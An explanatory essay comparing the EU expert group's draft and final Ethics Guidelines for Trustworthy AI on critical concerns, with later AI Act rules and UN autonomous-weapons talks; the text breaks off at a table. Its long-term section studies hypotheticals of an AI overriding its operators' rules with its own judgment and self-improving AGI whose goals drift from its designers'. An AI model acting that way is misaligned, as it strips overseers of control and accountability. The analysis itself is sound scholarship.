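# How the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI Treated Critical and Long-Term Concerns

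## The expert group, its two texts, and what it meant by a critical concern

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* are voluntary recommendations for people and organisations that build, deploy or use artificial intelligence in Europe. They were written by the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which the European Commission set up in June 2018. The group published the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) as a working document for public comment on 18 December, and the final text on 8 April 2019. Both versions list what the group called "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, the scoring of citizens, autonomous weapons, and some longer-term possibilities such as conscious machines. Between December and April the group rewrote the list, gave it a new definition and moved it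 from the first chapter to the end of the document. Some members had wanted a list of prohibitions.

### The group and its timetable

The Commission asked the group to write two texts. The first was a set of ethics guidelines for practitioners. The second was a set of policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and the member states, in which the group could call for new law. The guidelines could not be binding, because Commission expert groups have no power to make binding rules. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, pointed this out in reply to critics who had hoped for more. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, coordinated the group at the Commission. Her paper is a detailed insider account, but it also defends the process.

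Pekka Ala-Pietilä chaired the group. Its members came from 28 countries, and 44% of the experts were women. They included academics in ethics, philosophy, law, computer science and engineering, and representatives of consumer groups, other non-governmental organisations, trade unions and companies. The Commission wanted companies in the group because they would have to put voluntary guidelines into practice. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from firms such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 with lobbying associations included, which is half the group. By comparison, they counted four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, told them it was too industry-dominated. She also found it remarkable that the group had no academic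 expert on data protection.

The group's rules of procedure called for adoption by consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. Nobody did, so all 52 members assented to the final text, including those who attacked it in the press within days. They assented to the document as a whole, and its first page states that not every member agrees with every sentence.

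The group had little time for its size. It first met on 28 June 2018 and had until the end of the year to produce a draft. The consultation on that draft ran for about six weeks, to 1 February 2019, and drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page. Representatives of the member states gave their own feedback on 22 January. The group then had three more meetings after the consultation, the last on 18 and 19 March, to consider the feedback and settle its internal disputes. It published the final text on 8 April, and the Commission welcomed it the same day in a Communication.

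### Two definitions of a critical concern

In the expert group's draft, a critical concern is a use, application, sector or context of AI that may "run counter" to the rights and principles the group had just set out. The rights, taken from the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, were dignity, individual freedom, democracy and the rule of law, equality, and citizens' rights. The group used these rights to derive five principles, which it explained as "do good", "do no harm", "preserve human agency", "be fair" and "operate transparently".

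In the final text, a critical concern instead arises when a use of AI violates one of the three components of Trustworthy AI, which require AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. The draft had only two components, and one of them, "ethical purpose", mixed respect for the law with respect for moral principles. Smuha reports that numerous commenters objected to this, arguing that at best it confused readers and at worst it suggested that a company could offer ethics in place of legal compliance. The group set up a small legal task force to go through the document, which led to the separate "lawful" component. The group also dropped the principle "do good", over which members had disagreed sharply, and kept four others: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

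As worded, the later definition is wider. Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic system for a blameless purpose, but an attacker can easily trick the system. Under the final text, that failure of robustness is a critical concern, whereas under the draft one would have to argue from the harm principle that it was one. But the group held that each component is necessary for Trustworthy AI, so any system that falls short of trustworthiness now raises a critical concern by definition. The phrase therefore no longer marks out an especially grave class of uses, and readers have to rely on the listed examples to identify them.

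Neither definition settles what should happen once somebody has found a concern. A red line would rule out a use whatever its benefits, whereas a concern leaves the use open to weighing. The group clearly meant the word in this weaker sense, even in December. It introduced the list in the draft by calling for a balance between what should and what can be done with AI, and it accepted that identifying people is sometimes desirable, for instance to detect fraud or terrorist financing. Verbs like "run counter" and "violate" fit this sense a little awkwardly, because they suggest that a use has already been judged wrong. The law partly explains the mismatch, since most fundamental rights allow proportionate limits and a use can therefore restrict one without being wrong. But some rights allow no such limits, and "concern" is a mild word for uses that violate them.

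### From red lines to concerns

The list began as an attempt at prohibitions. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann had the task of defining red lines, meaning things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. Bergmann develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. By Metzinger's account, they organised several workshops and proposed red lines that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring of the kind found in China, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. The first four entries in the December draft cover these subjects, so the workshops' topics reached the public more or less intact, though they were no longer called red lines.

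Metzinger said the industry members pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the entire document. Pachl gave the same account and said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed DigitalEurope, a lobby association whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, did not want to comment. Slides by Metzinger (2019), dated 19 March, the last day of the group's last meeting, are consistent with these accounts. They list red lines alongside intent, implementation and use cases as topics for the guidelines, then note that there are no longer any non-negotiable red lines.

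Two named members with different backgrounds agree on the main point, which gives it considerable support. However, both were on the losing side, and the industry members' own account is missing. Comparing the two published texts doesn't help much, because the critical-concerns section of the expert group's draft already lacks the words "red line" and "non-negotiable". Any softening of that section happened before 18 December 2018, out of public view. The closest the draft comes to a prohibition is in the passage on citizens' rights, where the group wrote that citizens should "never" face systematic scoring by government.

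Smuha's account partly answers the charge of industry capture. The group adopted its text by consensus, so no one set of stakeholders could impose its views on the rest. On the most controversial points, members often did not divide along stakeholder lines. Bergmann's part in drafting the red lines supports this, since he came from a company. But Smuha's examples are artificial general intelligence and the principle of "do good", not the red lines, so the observation does not contradict Metzinger and Pachl. Consensus also favours opponents of a prohibition, because a prohibition needs everyone's agreement and a determined minority can hold out for a vaguer word. If consensus had failed, the fallback was a vote in a group where half the members came from industry or its associations.

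Metzinger took the quarrel public at once in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed for the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that called the guidelines a case of ethical white-washing. He explained the idea to a conference of university leaders that same month. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) quotes him as saying that ethics washing means cultivating ethical debates "in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. In extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and a compromise of which he was not proud, but also the best text in the world on the subject. He thought that, realistically, only the new Commission due to start work after the summer could now draw convincing red lines. The Swedish statistician Olle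 Haggstrom, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not adopt, endorsed the op-ed in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the day after the guidelines came out.

The op-ed also calls the phrase "Trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. The group had heard this objection during the consultation and responded by adding a paragraph to the final text, explaining that the term covers the people and organisations around a system as well as the machine. This answers the conceptual objection but not Metzinger's practical worry that an untrustworthy company or government with good, robust AI will behave badly more effectively.

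The charge of "ethics washing" has some support if it means that the guidelines delayed regulation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group interrupted its discussion of legislation in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the guidelines in time, and that this suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. The delay lasted only months. On 26 June 2019 the same 52 experts published their policy recommendations, which called for exploring binding regulation to tackle the critical concerns. *Algorithmic accountability*, a commentary by the digital-rights organisation Access Now, was also more hopeful about the voluntary guidelines. It argued that the step from voluntary adherence to regulation should be easier later on because the group had based its principles on the EU Charter.

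### The trade-off clause

The final text does contain one passage with some of the force of a prohibition. Commenters had asked what to do when principles conflict, such as when a measure that improves security also reduces privacy. The expert group's draft had said only that "There is no set way to deal with such trade-offs", and advised going back to the underlying rights and involving an ethics expert. The group wrote a fuller section for the April version. It says that developers and deployers should identify the conflict, weigh it and document their decision, and that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and not open to balancing. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the development, deployment and use of the system "should not proceed in that form".

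Metzinger overstated the case when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer had any non-negotiable ethical principles. It has at least one, dignity, and it also contains an instruction to stop. The final text is stricter than the draft on this point.

Still, the clause differs from a list of red lines. For example, a city might want to rate its residents' general integrity and allocate services accordingly. A red line against citizen scoring would rule this out before development began, and a journalist or a court could see from outside that the city had crossed it. Under the trade-off clause, the city that wants the system also judges the conflict, and it must stop only if it concludes that no acceptable balance exists. The words "in that form" also allow a developer to adjust the design and try again, which is sensible for a flawed medical tool but much less so for a practice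 that is wrong in any form. Because the clause names no specific uses, two organisations could apply it in good faith to the same project and reach different conclusions.

The general clause has some advantages. It covers uses that nobody thought of in 2018, which a list could not. Lists also leave borderline cases, as the draft's remarks on fraud detection show for identification. And in a voluntary document, a red line would have had no more legal force than the clause. Its main value would have been as early advice to lawmakers, agreed by half an industry, on which uses to ban. The clause is a reasonable rule for a conscientious developer, but it provides no such advice and is a poor substitute for decisions about particular uses.

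### From the first chapter to the last pages

In the December text, the list of concerns closed Chapter I, directly after the rights and principles. The group thus presented the concerns as places where AI may violate what Europe values, before it set out requirements for developers in Chapter II. It told readers to "remain vigilant for areas of critical concern" in the guidance at the end of Chapter I and again in the guidance at the front of the document. In April the group moved the concerns to a closing part that gives examples, after all three chapters, including the practical assessment list. There the concerns follow the examples of AI's opportunities.

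The likely reason is that commenters in the consultation disagreed about the draft's tone. Some found it too negative and others too optimistic, and putting benefits and dangers side by side is an obvious way to address both complaints. The draft was not especially negative, though, since its executive summary already stated that AI's benefits outweigh its risks on the whole.

The December draft opened its section on critical concerns with a notice that the section had "sparked lively discussions" and that the members "did not reach agreement" on how far the listed areas raise concerns. The notice also asked the public for specific input. The April text dropped the request, which a finished document didn't need, but it could have kept the admission of disagreement, since some topics remained controversial "until the very last", in Smuha's words. In its closing part, a footnote on long-term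 risks mentions that members were divided, but nothing indicates that they disagreed about the other four concerns. These concerns come after the three chapters and the assessment list, so a company can complete the assessment without reading about them.

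## Identification, covert AI, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons: draft against final text

The group kept the first four concerns in its April text but rewrote all of them. Companies and governments were already using AI in these ways in 2018, or were close to it, so the members were arguing about products that had customers. Some edits removed a safeguard and others added one, and in places the group did both in a single paragraph.

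Two later documents help in judging the edits. The first is the *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* of June 2019, in which the same experts could ask for binding law. The second is the AI Act, a binding EU law whose rules apply in stages. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Smuha notes in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

| Concern | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 | Effect of the change |
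|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Default assumption that people have not consented | Clear basis in existing law; meaningful consent only where consent is that basis | Clearer, but weaker as ethical guidance |
| Covert AI | Duty to disclose; warning about mass manipulation; androids | Duty to disclose; no warning; human-like robots and avatars | Same duty, weaker argument for it |
| Citizen scoring | Public authorities; opt-out built into the design; government scoring "never" allowed | Private actors too; right to challenge scores; qualified opt-out; no "never" | Stronger entry, but a lost prohibition |
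| Autonomous weapons | Humans responsible for all casualties; possible cut in collateral damage | Neither statement; same support for the European Parliament's resolution | Roughly even |

### Identification

The expert group's draft discussed this concern under the heading "Identification without Consent". The section covered technology, above all face recognition, that lets a public body or a company recognise individual people automatically and on a large scale. The draft asked for a distinction between identifying a person (a stadium gate matches a face to a season ticket) and tracking a person (a network of cameras follows the same face around a city). It also asked for a distinction between watching one suspect and watching everybody who walks past.

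The group worried that identification could undermine people's autonomy. A person whom any camera can recognise has little say over who knows where they are. Asking for consent does not solve the problem if people give it as they do on the web, where "consumers give consent without consideration". The group had the same worry about supposedly anonymous data that somebody can link back to a name.

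The draft's examples of identification are a little muddled. Alongside face recognition, the group listed lie detection and personality assessment from micro-expressions, which are brief, involuntary facial movements. These methods infer what someone feels or is like, and they can do so without identifying the person. The confusion remained in the final text. In the AI Act, EU legislators later set different rules for identifying people and for reading their emotions.

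Detecting financial crime, which the group accepted as a reason to identify people, is a borderline case. Most people would want a bank to check a new customer's face against a passport photograph, and letting a money launderer refuse would defeat the purpose. Consent is therefore the wrong test for some kinds of identification. A supermarket that scans every shopper's face for known shoplifters is also trying to prevent crime, but this case is harder because it scans hundreds of innocent people to find one thief.

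In such cases, the draft required the operator to assume that people had not consented, unless existing law or "the protection of core values" clearly warranted automatic identification. The group dropped this default in April. The final text requires a clear basis in existing law and asks for meaningful, verified consent only where consent is the legal basis.

The new version is more accurate about the law, since consent is only one of six possible grounds for processing personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Another is a legal obligation. The new wording also closes a gap, because under the draft the supermarket could have claimed to be protecting a core value such as security, whereas now it has to point to a law. But a company in Europe needed a legal basis anyway, so the April requirement mostly repeats what the GDPR already required. The draft went further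 by giving developers a default to follow when the law was vague. Ethics guidelines are most useful in such cases, so the passage is weaker without that default.

In June 2019 the group asked governments to protect people from unjustified biometric tracking and identification, and to keep exceptions such as national security necessary and proportionate. Article 5 of the AI Act now bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification (for example, live face recognition) in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding abduction victims or preventing a terrorist attack. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Berlin-based organisation AlgorithmWatch also lists a ban on building face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping. A supermarket's biometric scanning falls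 outside the police ban and remains mainly a matter for the GDPR.

### Covert AI systems

A covert AI system is one that people deal with without knowing it is a machine. The group wrote in the draft that a human "always has to know" whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, and it made developers and deployers responsible for ensuring this. They could do so by telling people, or by letting them "request and validate the fact".

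The group's main argument for disclosure was that, without it, those who control AI could manipulate humans "on an unprecedented scale". A company with a good chatbot can befriend a million people, far more than any confidence trickster could, and learn from each conversation what works. The group also mentioned subtler effects of confusing humans with machines, including emotional attachment and a "reduction of the value of being human".

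In April the group kept the duty and suggested disclaimers as a way to meet it. It deleted the warning about manipulation, which was the best argument for the duty, but kept the mention of subtler effects. A reader of the final text could therefore take covert AI for a problem of confusion or loneliness and miss that somebody may be profiting from it. The group also narrowed the duty to direct interaction. The draft's passage on human autonomy had included a right to know about "direct or indirect interaction with AI systems", which would also cover a letter in which a bank clerk passes on a machine's decision.

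The change on robots, by contrast, was an improvement. The draft classed androids, meaning robots built to look as human as possible, as covert AI systems. The final text refers to human-like robots and also covers avatars (human figures on a screen), which matters because avatars were already far more common than convincing androids. Both versions call for careful ethical assessment before anyone develops such machines.

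The disclosure duty was also more prominent in the final document than the other three concerns. The group included it under transparency, one of its seven key requirements. The European Commission summarises that requirement partly as humans needing "to be aware that they are interacting with an AI system". A company working through the main chapters would therefore read about the duty even if it never reached the list of concerns at the back.

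The June 2019 recommendations went further and proposed requiring AI systems to identify themselves wherever users could reasonably take them for human. Article 50(1) of the AI Act has imposed such a duty since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Providers must design interactive systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction. This is stricter than either of the group's texts, which would have accepted a system that disclosed it was AI only when asked.

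The duty has two exceptions. The first is for interactions that are obviously with a machine. The European Commission (2026) reads this narrowly, as covering cases with "almost no doubt left". A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal doesn't qualify, for example. The second is for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, and the Commission's examples include an AI undercover agent. Neither of the group's texts mentions this police exception to its "always".

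#### The filtered voice

The group named a human voice filtered by AI as a hard case in both versions but did not resolve it. A call-centre worker might use software that changes her voice and accent. She could truthfully tell a customer that he is talking to a human, even though the voice he hears is artificial. The same software could make a fraudster sound like the customer's daughter, and a rule that only distinguishes humans from machines would not cover this kind of deception.

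The AI Act doesn't clearly cover this case either. Article 50(1) applies only to systems that themselves hold a direct, two-way exchange with a person. The European Commission excludes automated translation and conversations between humans in which AI only assists, such as when customer-service staff use AI tools. A voice filter is similar because the worker decides what to say, so Article 50(1) probably doesn't apply to it.

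Other parts of Article 50 come closer. Under Article 50(2), providers must put machine-readable marks on audio that their systems generate or substantially alter, and the Commission gives a manipulated voice recording as an example. There are exceptions for standard editing and for some short-lived, real-time content, which may cover a live call. Under Article 50(4), whoever deploys a deepfake must label it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that the Commission interprets "deepfake" broadly, to include imitations of anyone who could plausibly have existed. A cloned daughter's voice would very likely qualify, and so might the call-centre worker's new one. In effect, the law treats the filtered voice as manipulated content, regardless of who is speaking. This is a sensible way to avoid the group's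 puzzle for honest businesses, which face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but it will do less about fraudsters, who do not intend to label their content.

### Citizen scoring

The group distinguished normative scoring, which rates people's "moral personality" or "ethical integrity" in general, from domain-specific scoring, which measures performance in one field, such as school marks or penalty points on a driving licence. The group worried about large-scale normative scoring because people who know that a score affects them everywhere will change how they live to protect it, and so lose freedom even if the score is accurate.

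The April version is better in several respects. The draft named only public authorities as a danger. The group added private actors, which matters because a platform or an insurer can hold more data on a person than the town hall does. The group also added discrimination as a second concern, and required a clear justification for any scoring, along with proportionate and fair measures. It warned that transparency alone doesn't make a score fair. For example, a tenant who is marked down for her postcode is still at a disadvantage even if she can read the formula.

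The change to the opt-out is mostly sensible, though it looks like a retreat. In the draft, the group called an opt-out ideal for scoring in a limited field and then told developers to build one in. Taken literally, this would let a reckless driver opt out of penalty points. In the final text, the group asks for an opt-out where people can use it without detriment, and otherwise for a way to challenge and correct the score. For most people the right to correct a wrong score is worth more, since opting out of a credit score, for example, may mean getting no loan. The weaker part is that developers need to design in an opt-out only where fundamental rights and the needs of a democratic society require it, which leaves them a good deal of room to decide that no opt-out is required.

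The group deleted an important statement from the draft, that government should "never" score citizens systematically. The final text's passage on citizens' rights also omits the draft's right to be informed about government's automated treatment of one's data and to opt out of it. The word "never" contradicted the group's own acceptance of scoring in a single field, because penalty points are systematic scoring by government. But the group could have fixed this by inserting the word "normative" instead of dropping the prohibition altogether.

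In June 2019, the same experts who had settled for "concern" in April recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals with AI. Members who opposed red lines in an ethics document may have minded them less in advice to legislators, who would still have to write the details. Criticism in the press may also have had some effect.

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act contains such a ban, in force since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. It covers public and private scoring of people's social behaviour or personality over time, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The ban therefore depends on how the person is treated rather than on what the score measures, which was the group's test. A city that rated its residents' integrity but never used the ratings might not break this rule, though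 it would worry the group.

Scoring welfare claimants for fraud risk is the borderline case under either test. The score serves one field, so the group would probably have called it domain-specific. But it can draw on facts from all over a person's life, and a high score can cost a family its income. Agence Europe's *NGOs call on European Commission to prioritise fundamental rights* describes a joint statement by 21 organisations, issued before the ban took effect, which asked the Commission to clarify that the ban includes existing scoring in "welfare and migration procedures". Under the Act, much depends on where the data came from. An office that marks people down for their friends or their browsing strays much further from its task than one that checks declared income against tax records.

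### Lethal autonomous weapons

In the draft, the group defined lethal autonomous weapon systems as weapons that can operate without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". It said these range from missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines that decide "whom, when and where to fight". The group feared an uncontrollable arms race, and battlefields where humans have given up nearly all control without addressing the risk of malfunction. The final text repeats these fears.

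It is hard to determine where meaningful control ends, and neither text offers a way to do so. A soldier might launch a drone towards a road and tell it to destroy any tank it finds within the next hour. The soldier has chosen the area, the time and the type of target, but the drone chooses which vehicle to hit, and by then a school bus may have pulled up beside that vehicle. The soldier may still be in control when the drone is limited to one road for an hour, but that would be difficult to say if it had a week and a whole province.

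In April the group removed two statements that had opposing implications. One was that human beings "are, and must remain, responsible and accountable for all casualties". This was the passage's only firm rule, and it addressed the difficulty of assigning blame. If a drone hits a bus, the soldier didn't choose the target, the programmer didn't know about it, and each can blame the other or the machine. The rule would have made some human responsible without settling which one. The final text mentions accountability only as one of the subjects on which the European Parliament wants a common position.

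The other deleted statement was that LAWS can reduce collateral damage, "e.g. saving selectively children". The argument is worth considering, because a machine doesn't panic or take revenge, and using one might save lives if it could tell civilians from fighters better than a frightened soldier can. But the group gave no evidence that any weapon could do this, and the claim was hard to reconcile with its own warning about malfunction. Deleting the claim made the passage more consistent and more critical of the weapons.

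The two deletions roughly cancel out, because the most important sentence remained. Both versions say, in these or similar words, that the group "stands with" the Parliament's resolution of 12 September 2018, which called for international negotiations on a legally binding ban on weapons without meaningful human control. By endorsing the resolution, the group indirectly backed a prohibition, which it did for none of the other three concerns. One of Metzinger and Bergmann's proposed red lines thus partly survived, though readers have to look up the resolution to find it. In June 2019 the group also proposed a moratorium on developing offensive LAWS.

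The AI Act does not regulate military autonomous weapons, because Article 2(3) excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Legislators left these weapons to the member states and international law. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices repeat the exclusion, which also applies to identification when an intelligence service scans faces purely for national security.

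At the United Nations, states discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already bans blinding lasers and whose members decide by consensus. At its seventh review conference in November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Nearly 100 countries supported negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). After five days and a night of negotiations, the 128 participating states agreed on 21 November to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years.

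An "instrument" need not be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia led to a weaker agreement, which leaves open whether any future measures will be binding. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the conference ended without a mandate for a treaty, so the talks will continue until 2028. Eight years after the resolution that the group endorsed, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though the general laws of war apply to them as to any other weapon.

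## The draft's long-term concerns: artificial consciousness, moral agents and self-improving AI

Unlike the other four entries on the December list, the fifth named technologies that nobody was selling or using. The expert group titled it "Potential longer-term concerns" and gave it a single paragraph, with most of the substance in four footnotes. A notice above the paragraph called the topic "highly controversial" among the members. In April the group reduced the named examples to a footnote.

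The draft gave three examples of long-term concerns: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and unsupervised, recursively self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI). These are separate possibilities with separate dangers, though films tend to combine them in one machine. An argument against one may not apply to the others.

### What the footnotes define

The group defined artificial consciousness as AI systems that "may have a subjective experience". A being has subjective experience if being it feels like something, as it does for a dog but presumably not for a thermostat. The group feared that conscious machines could suffer in large numbers, which is plausible because software is easy to copy. It also thought that some of these machines might have to count as "ethical objects" with rights, in which case a company could no longer delete them as freely as ordinary software.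 The group admitted that there was no widely accepted theory of consciousness, but pointed out that laboratories in France, the USA and Japan had already declared artificial consciousness their goal.

An artificial moral agent autonomously makes normative judgments and acts on them. A hospital program that assigns beds by the doctors' priority rule would become one if it concluded that the rule was unfair to old people and started using its own rule instead. The group worried that humans would then lose responsibility and accountability. If a patient died under the new rule, the doctors could say that they never chose it. The group also saw a threat to people's self-determination, since the program would decide for them what is right.

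An AGI is a system that can work across most fields, as a person can. It is recursively self-improving if it can develop a more powerful successor, which can then do the same. The danger is that the system's goals change along the way. However carefully the designers build human values into the first generation, they do not build the later ones. If, for illustration, each generation passed on 99% of what the designers cared about, only about 37% would be left after 100 generations. Real values don't decay this neatly, and a capable system might check its successors more carefully than people would. The group claimed only that nobody could guarantee that the goals would survive. The group excluded systems that merely learn from experience and update their internal models.

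A system could be conscious, a moral agent or self-improving without being either of the other two. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, points out that intelligence and consciousness are not conceptually linked, so a rather stupid machine might suffer intensely. He also argues that a moral agent needs neither consciousness nor superintelligence, and the hospital program has neither. A self-improving AGI could work only on designing better computer chips, without feeling anything or holding views on right and wrong.

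Artificial consciousness might still lead to artificial moral agents. In a scenario that Metzinger calls speculative, machines that suffer learn to recognise suffering in others, come to see it as a shared problem and impose moral duties on themselves. They might then assert their own dignity and conclude that humans, who ignored that dignity, don't belong to their moral community. Each step in this chain could fail to happen.

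### The argument from risk

The draft's case for taking such things seriously is short. With one unstated step made explicit, it runs as follows:

1. All current AI is specific to one domain, and trained scientists and engineers have to specify its targets precisely.
2. Over a longer period one can identify much worse cases, although this is speculation.
3. The probability of these cases may be very low from today's perspective, but in some of them the harm could be very high.
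4. A sensible assessment of risk considers the size of a harm as well as its probability.
5. People should therefore keep these cases in view and invest in reducing the uncertainty about them.

The first premise is a concession, because it explains why the dangers looked remote in 2018. If it is false, the argument becomes stronger.

The usual way to combine probability and harm is to multiply them. As an invented example, a fault in a benefits system might have a 50% chance of harming 10,000 people, and a self-improving AGI might have one chance in 10,000 of harming 8 billion. The expected harm is 5,000 people for the fault and 800,000 for the AGI. Research that lowered the AGI risk by a hundredth would spare 8,000 people on average, more than fixing the benefits system would.

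If the chance is instead one in 10 billion, the AGI would be expected to harm less than one person, and the same research would be nearly worthless. The result depends almost entirely on this probability, which nobody knows.

The group made this difficulty worse in its last footnote. It defined a "black swan" as a high-impact event so rare that it might never have occurred before, and concluded that its probability is "not computable using scientific methods". If nobody can compute the probability, it is hard to see how anybody could know that it is very low. The group did hedge by writing "may be very low", and perhaps it didn't mean its three examples to be black swans, since it listed black swans next to long-term risks. But nobody had observed a self-improving AGI either, so the footnote's reasoning applies to it just as well.

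That reason is also inadequate, because a risk can sometimes be estimated without past cases. Engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown in a new type of reactor before one has ever happened by combining the failure rates of its pumps and valves. Nobody can do the same for artificial consciousness at present, because without a theory of consciousness nobody knows which parts of a system matter.

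The modest conclusion still holds despite these objections. Some research is justified if the harm would be great, nobody has shown the probability to be negligible, and the research is affordable and might find something. Ignorance is a reason to investigate, and a theory of consciousness would help estimate the probability of machine suffering, as the pump data do for reactor failure. But the argument doesn't show how much to spend, or whether these risks deserve money before others. It is also very permissive, because it could justify funding research into an alien invasion unless something makes the three examples more credible.

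### Unrealistic, or a distraction

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks that nothing in computer science, as we know it or can foresee it, makes superintelligent machines even remotely plausible. He is not hostile to AI ethics, and the group took its term "explicability" from an article he had co-written. *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022) accepts that such machines are logically possible but calls this a very weak claim. It is also logically possible that a china teapot is orbiting the sun, to use Bertrand Russell's example, or that you are the first immortal human, but nobody should plan on either.

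He doesn't accept past progress as evidence of this kind. Growth that looks exponential often levels off, and he quotes a joke from *The Economist* that turkeys, which had more than doubled in weight since 1929, would eventually dwarf the planet. He also argues that progress on narrow tasks leads nowhere near real intelligence, just as climbing a tree is not the first step towards the moon. He had already called true AI "utterly implausible" in an earlier essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*

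Floridi also objects on moral grounds. He considers it irresponsible to speculate about "Hollywood scenarios" when 2.2 billion people lack safely managed drinking water and the climate is changing. He calls the fear of superintelligence a rich-world preoccupation and says the serious risk is people misusing the technology they have.

These arguments are not equally strong against all three concerns. Floridi's main target is a superintelligence that dominates humanity, which is closest to the group's self-improving AGI. He is right that nobody seems able to explain how consciousness could emerge from a computer, but nobody can fully explain how it emerges from a brain either, even though it does. His essay has little bearing on moral agents, which need not be superintelligent.

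Floridi's own theory partly undermines even his case against self-improving AGI. He believes that AI has separated agency from intelligence, so machines with no understanding can outperform people at more and more tasks. He describes programs that improve by using their own output, like a pair of knives sharpening each other. The group's concern requires only this kind of agency, since a machine wouldn't have to understand what it was doing to build a better one.

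Metzinger answers the charge that these concerns are unrealistic by arguing that people's intuitions are unreliable here, because cognitive biases make any risk of unknown probability look like science fiction. This shows that a feeling of unreality is poor evidence against a risk, but it doesn't provide the evidence for the risk that Floridi asked for. Metzinger argues more convincingly that taking a risk is itself a moral act and that it matters who bears the risk. Experts who play down a danger to themselves accept it voluntarily, but a future machine that can suffer will not have agreed to it.

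The charge of distraction has some force, since experts with half a year to write guidelines can't discuss everything, but it would be a stronger objection to a document mainly about superintelligence. The draft had about 30 pages, and its one paragraph on the long term asked for research. Its four other critical concerns were all about present or near-term uses. The long-term paragraph is unlikely to have taken attention from problems such as access to drinking water. The dispute is also about more than evidence. *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (Simeone, 2022) compares Floridi with Nick Bostrom, the best-known writer on superintelligence, and finds many hidden assumptions and values in the debate.

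### Metzinger's moratorium

Metzinger draws a much stronger conclusion from the same ignorance than the group did. He proposes a global ban until 2050 on "synthetic phenomenology", his term for research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He also wants funding during the ban for research into what suffering is. The findings might justify lifting the ban early or extending it.

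Metzinger starts from the principle that one should never risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines could increase it greatly and irreversibly, since they might one day far outnumber humans. Without a good theory of consciousness or suffering, nobody can calculate this risk, and Metzinger holds that running incalculable risks this large is unethical. Companies would also have a reason to build suffering into machines if it made the machines learn faster by giving them a motive they couldn't switch off.

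Metzinger then offers four necessary conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a pain as its own. It must be able to have states that it wants to end. And it must experience these states as real, without being able to recognise them as representations and distance itself from them. He doesn't claim that the four together are sufficient, but as a precaution he would give moral consideration to any system that met them all.

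Each condition is necessary for suffering, so blocking any one of them would prevent it. An engineer might build a robot that experiences damage to its arm as a reading on a gauge rather than as its own pain. This would be a way to avoid the ban, but it may not work. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts that a machine could have the benefits of pain, which regulates behaviour, without the suffering.

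*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects the proposal as unsound, arguing that it rests on a category error. A category error assigns a property to the wrong kind of thing, such as weight to a number. But showing that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to suffer would require a theory of consciousness, which nobody has.

Another reason to hesitate over the ban is that Metzinger puts reducing suffering ahead of increasing happiness. A reader who weighs them equally could reply that the ban might also prevent a great many happy machines from existing. Metzinger also concedes that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be what first produces it. His ban is therefore harder to defend than the group's request for research, which people can support without taking a view on either point.

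### The draft's conditions in late 2026

The group thought all three examples "still seem to belong to the very distant future". Eight years later, some of the conditions in its paragraph and footnotes have changed a lot.

| Condition in the draft | Late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
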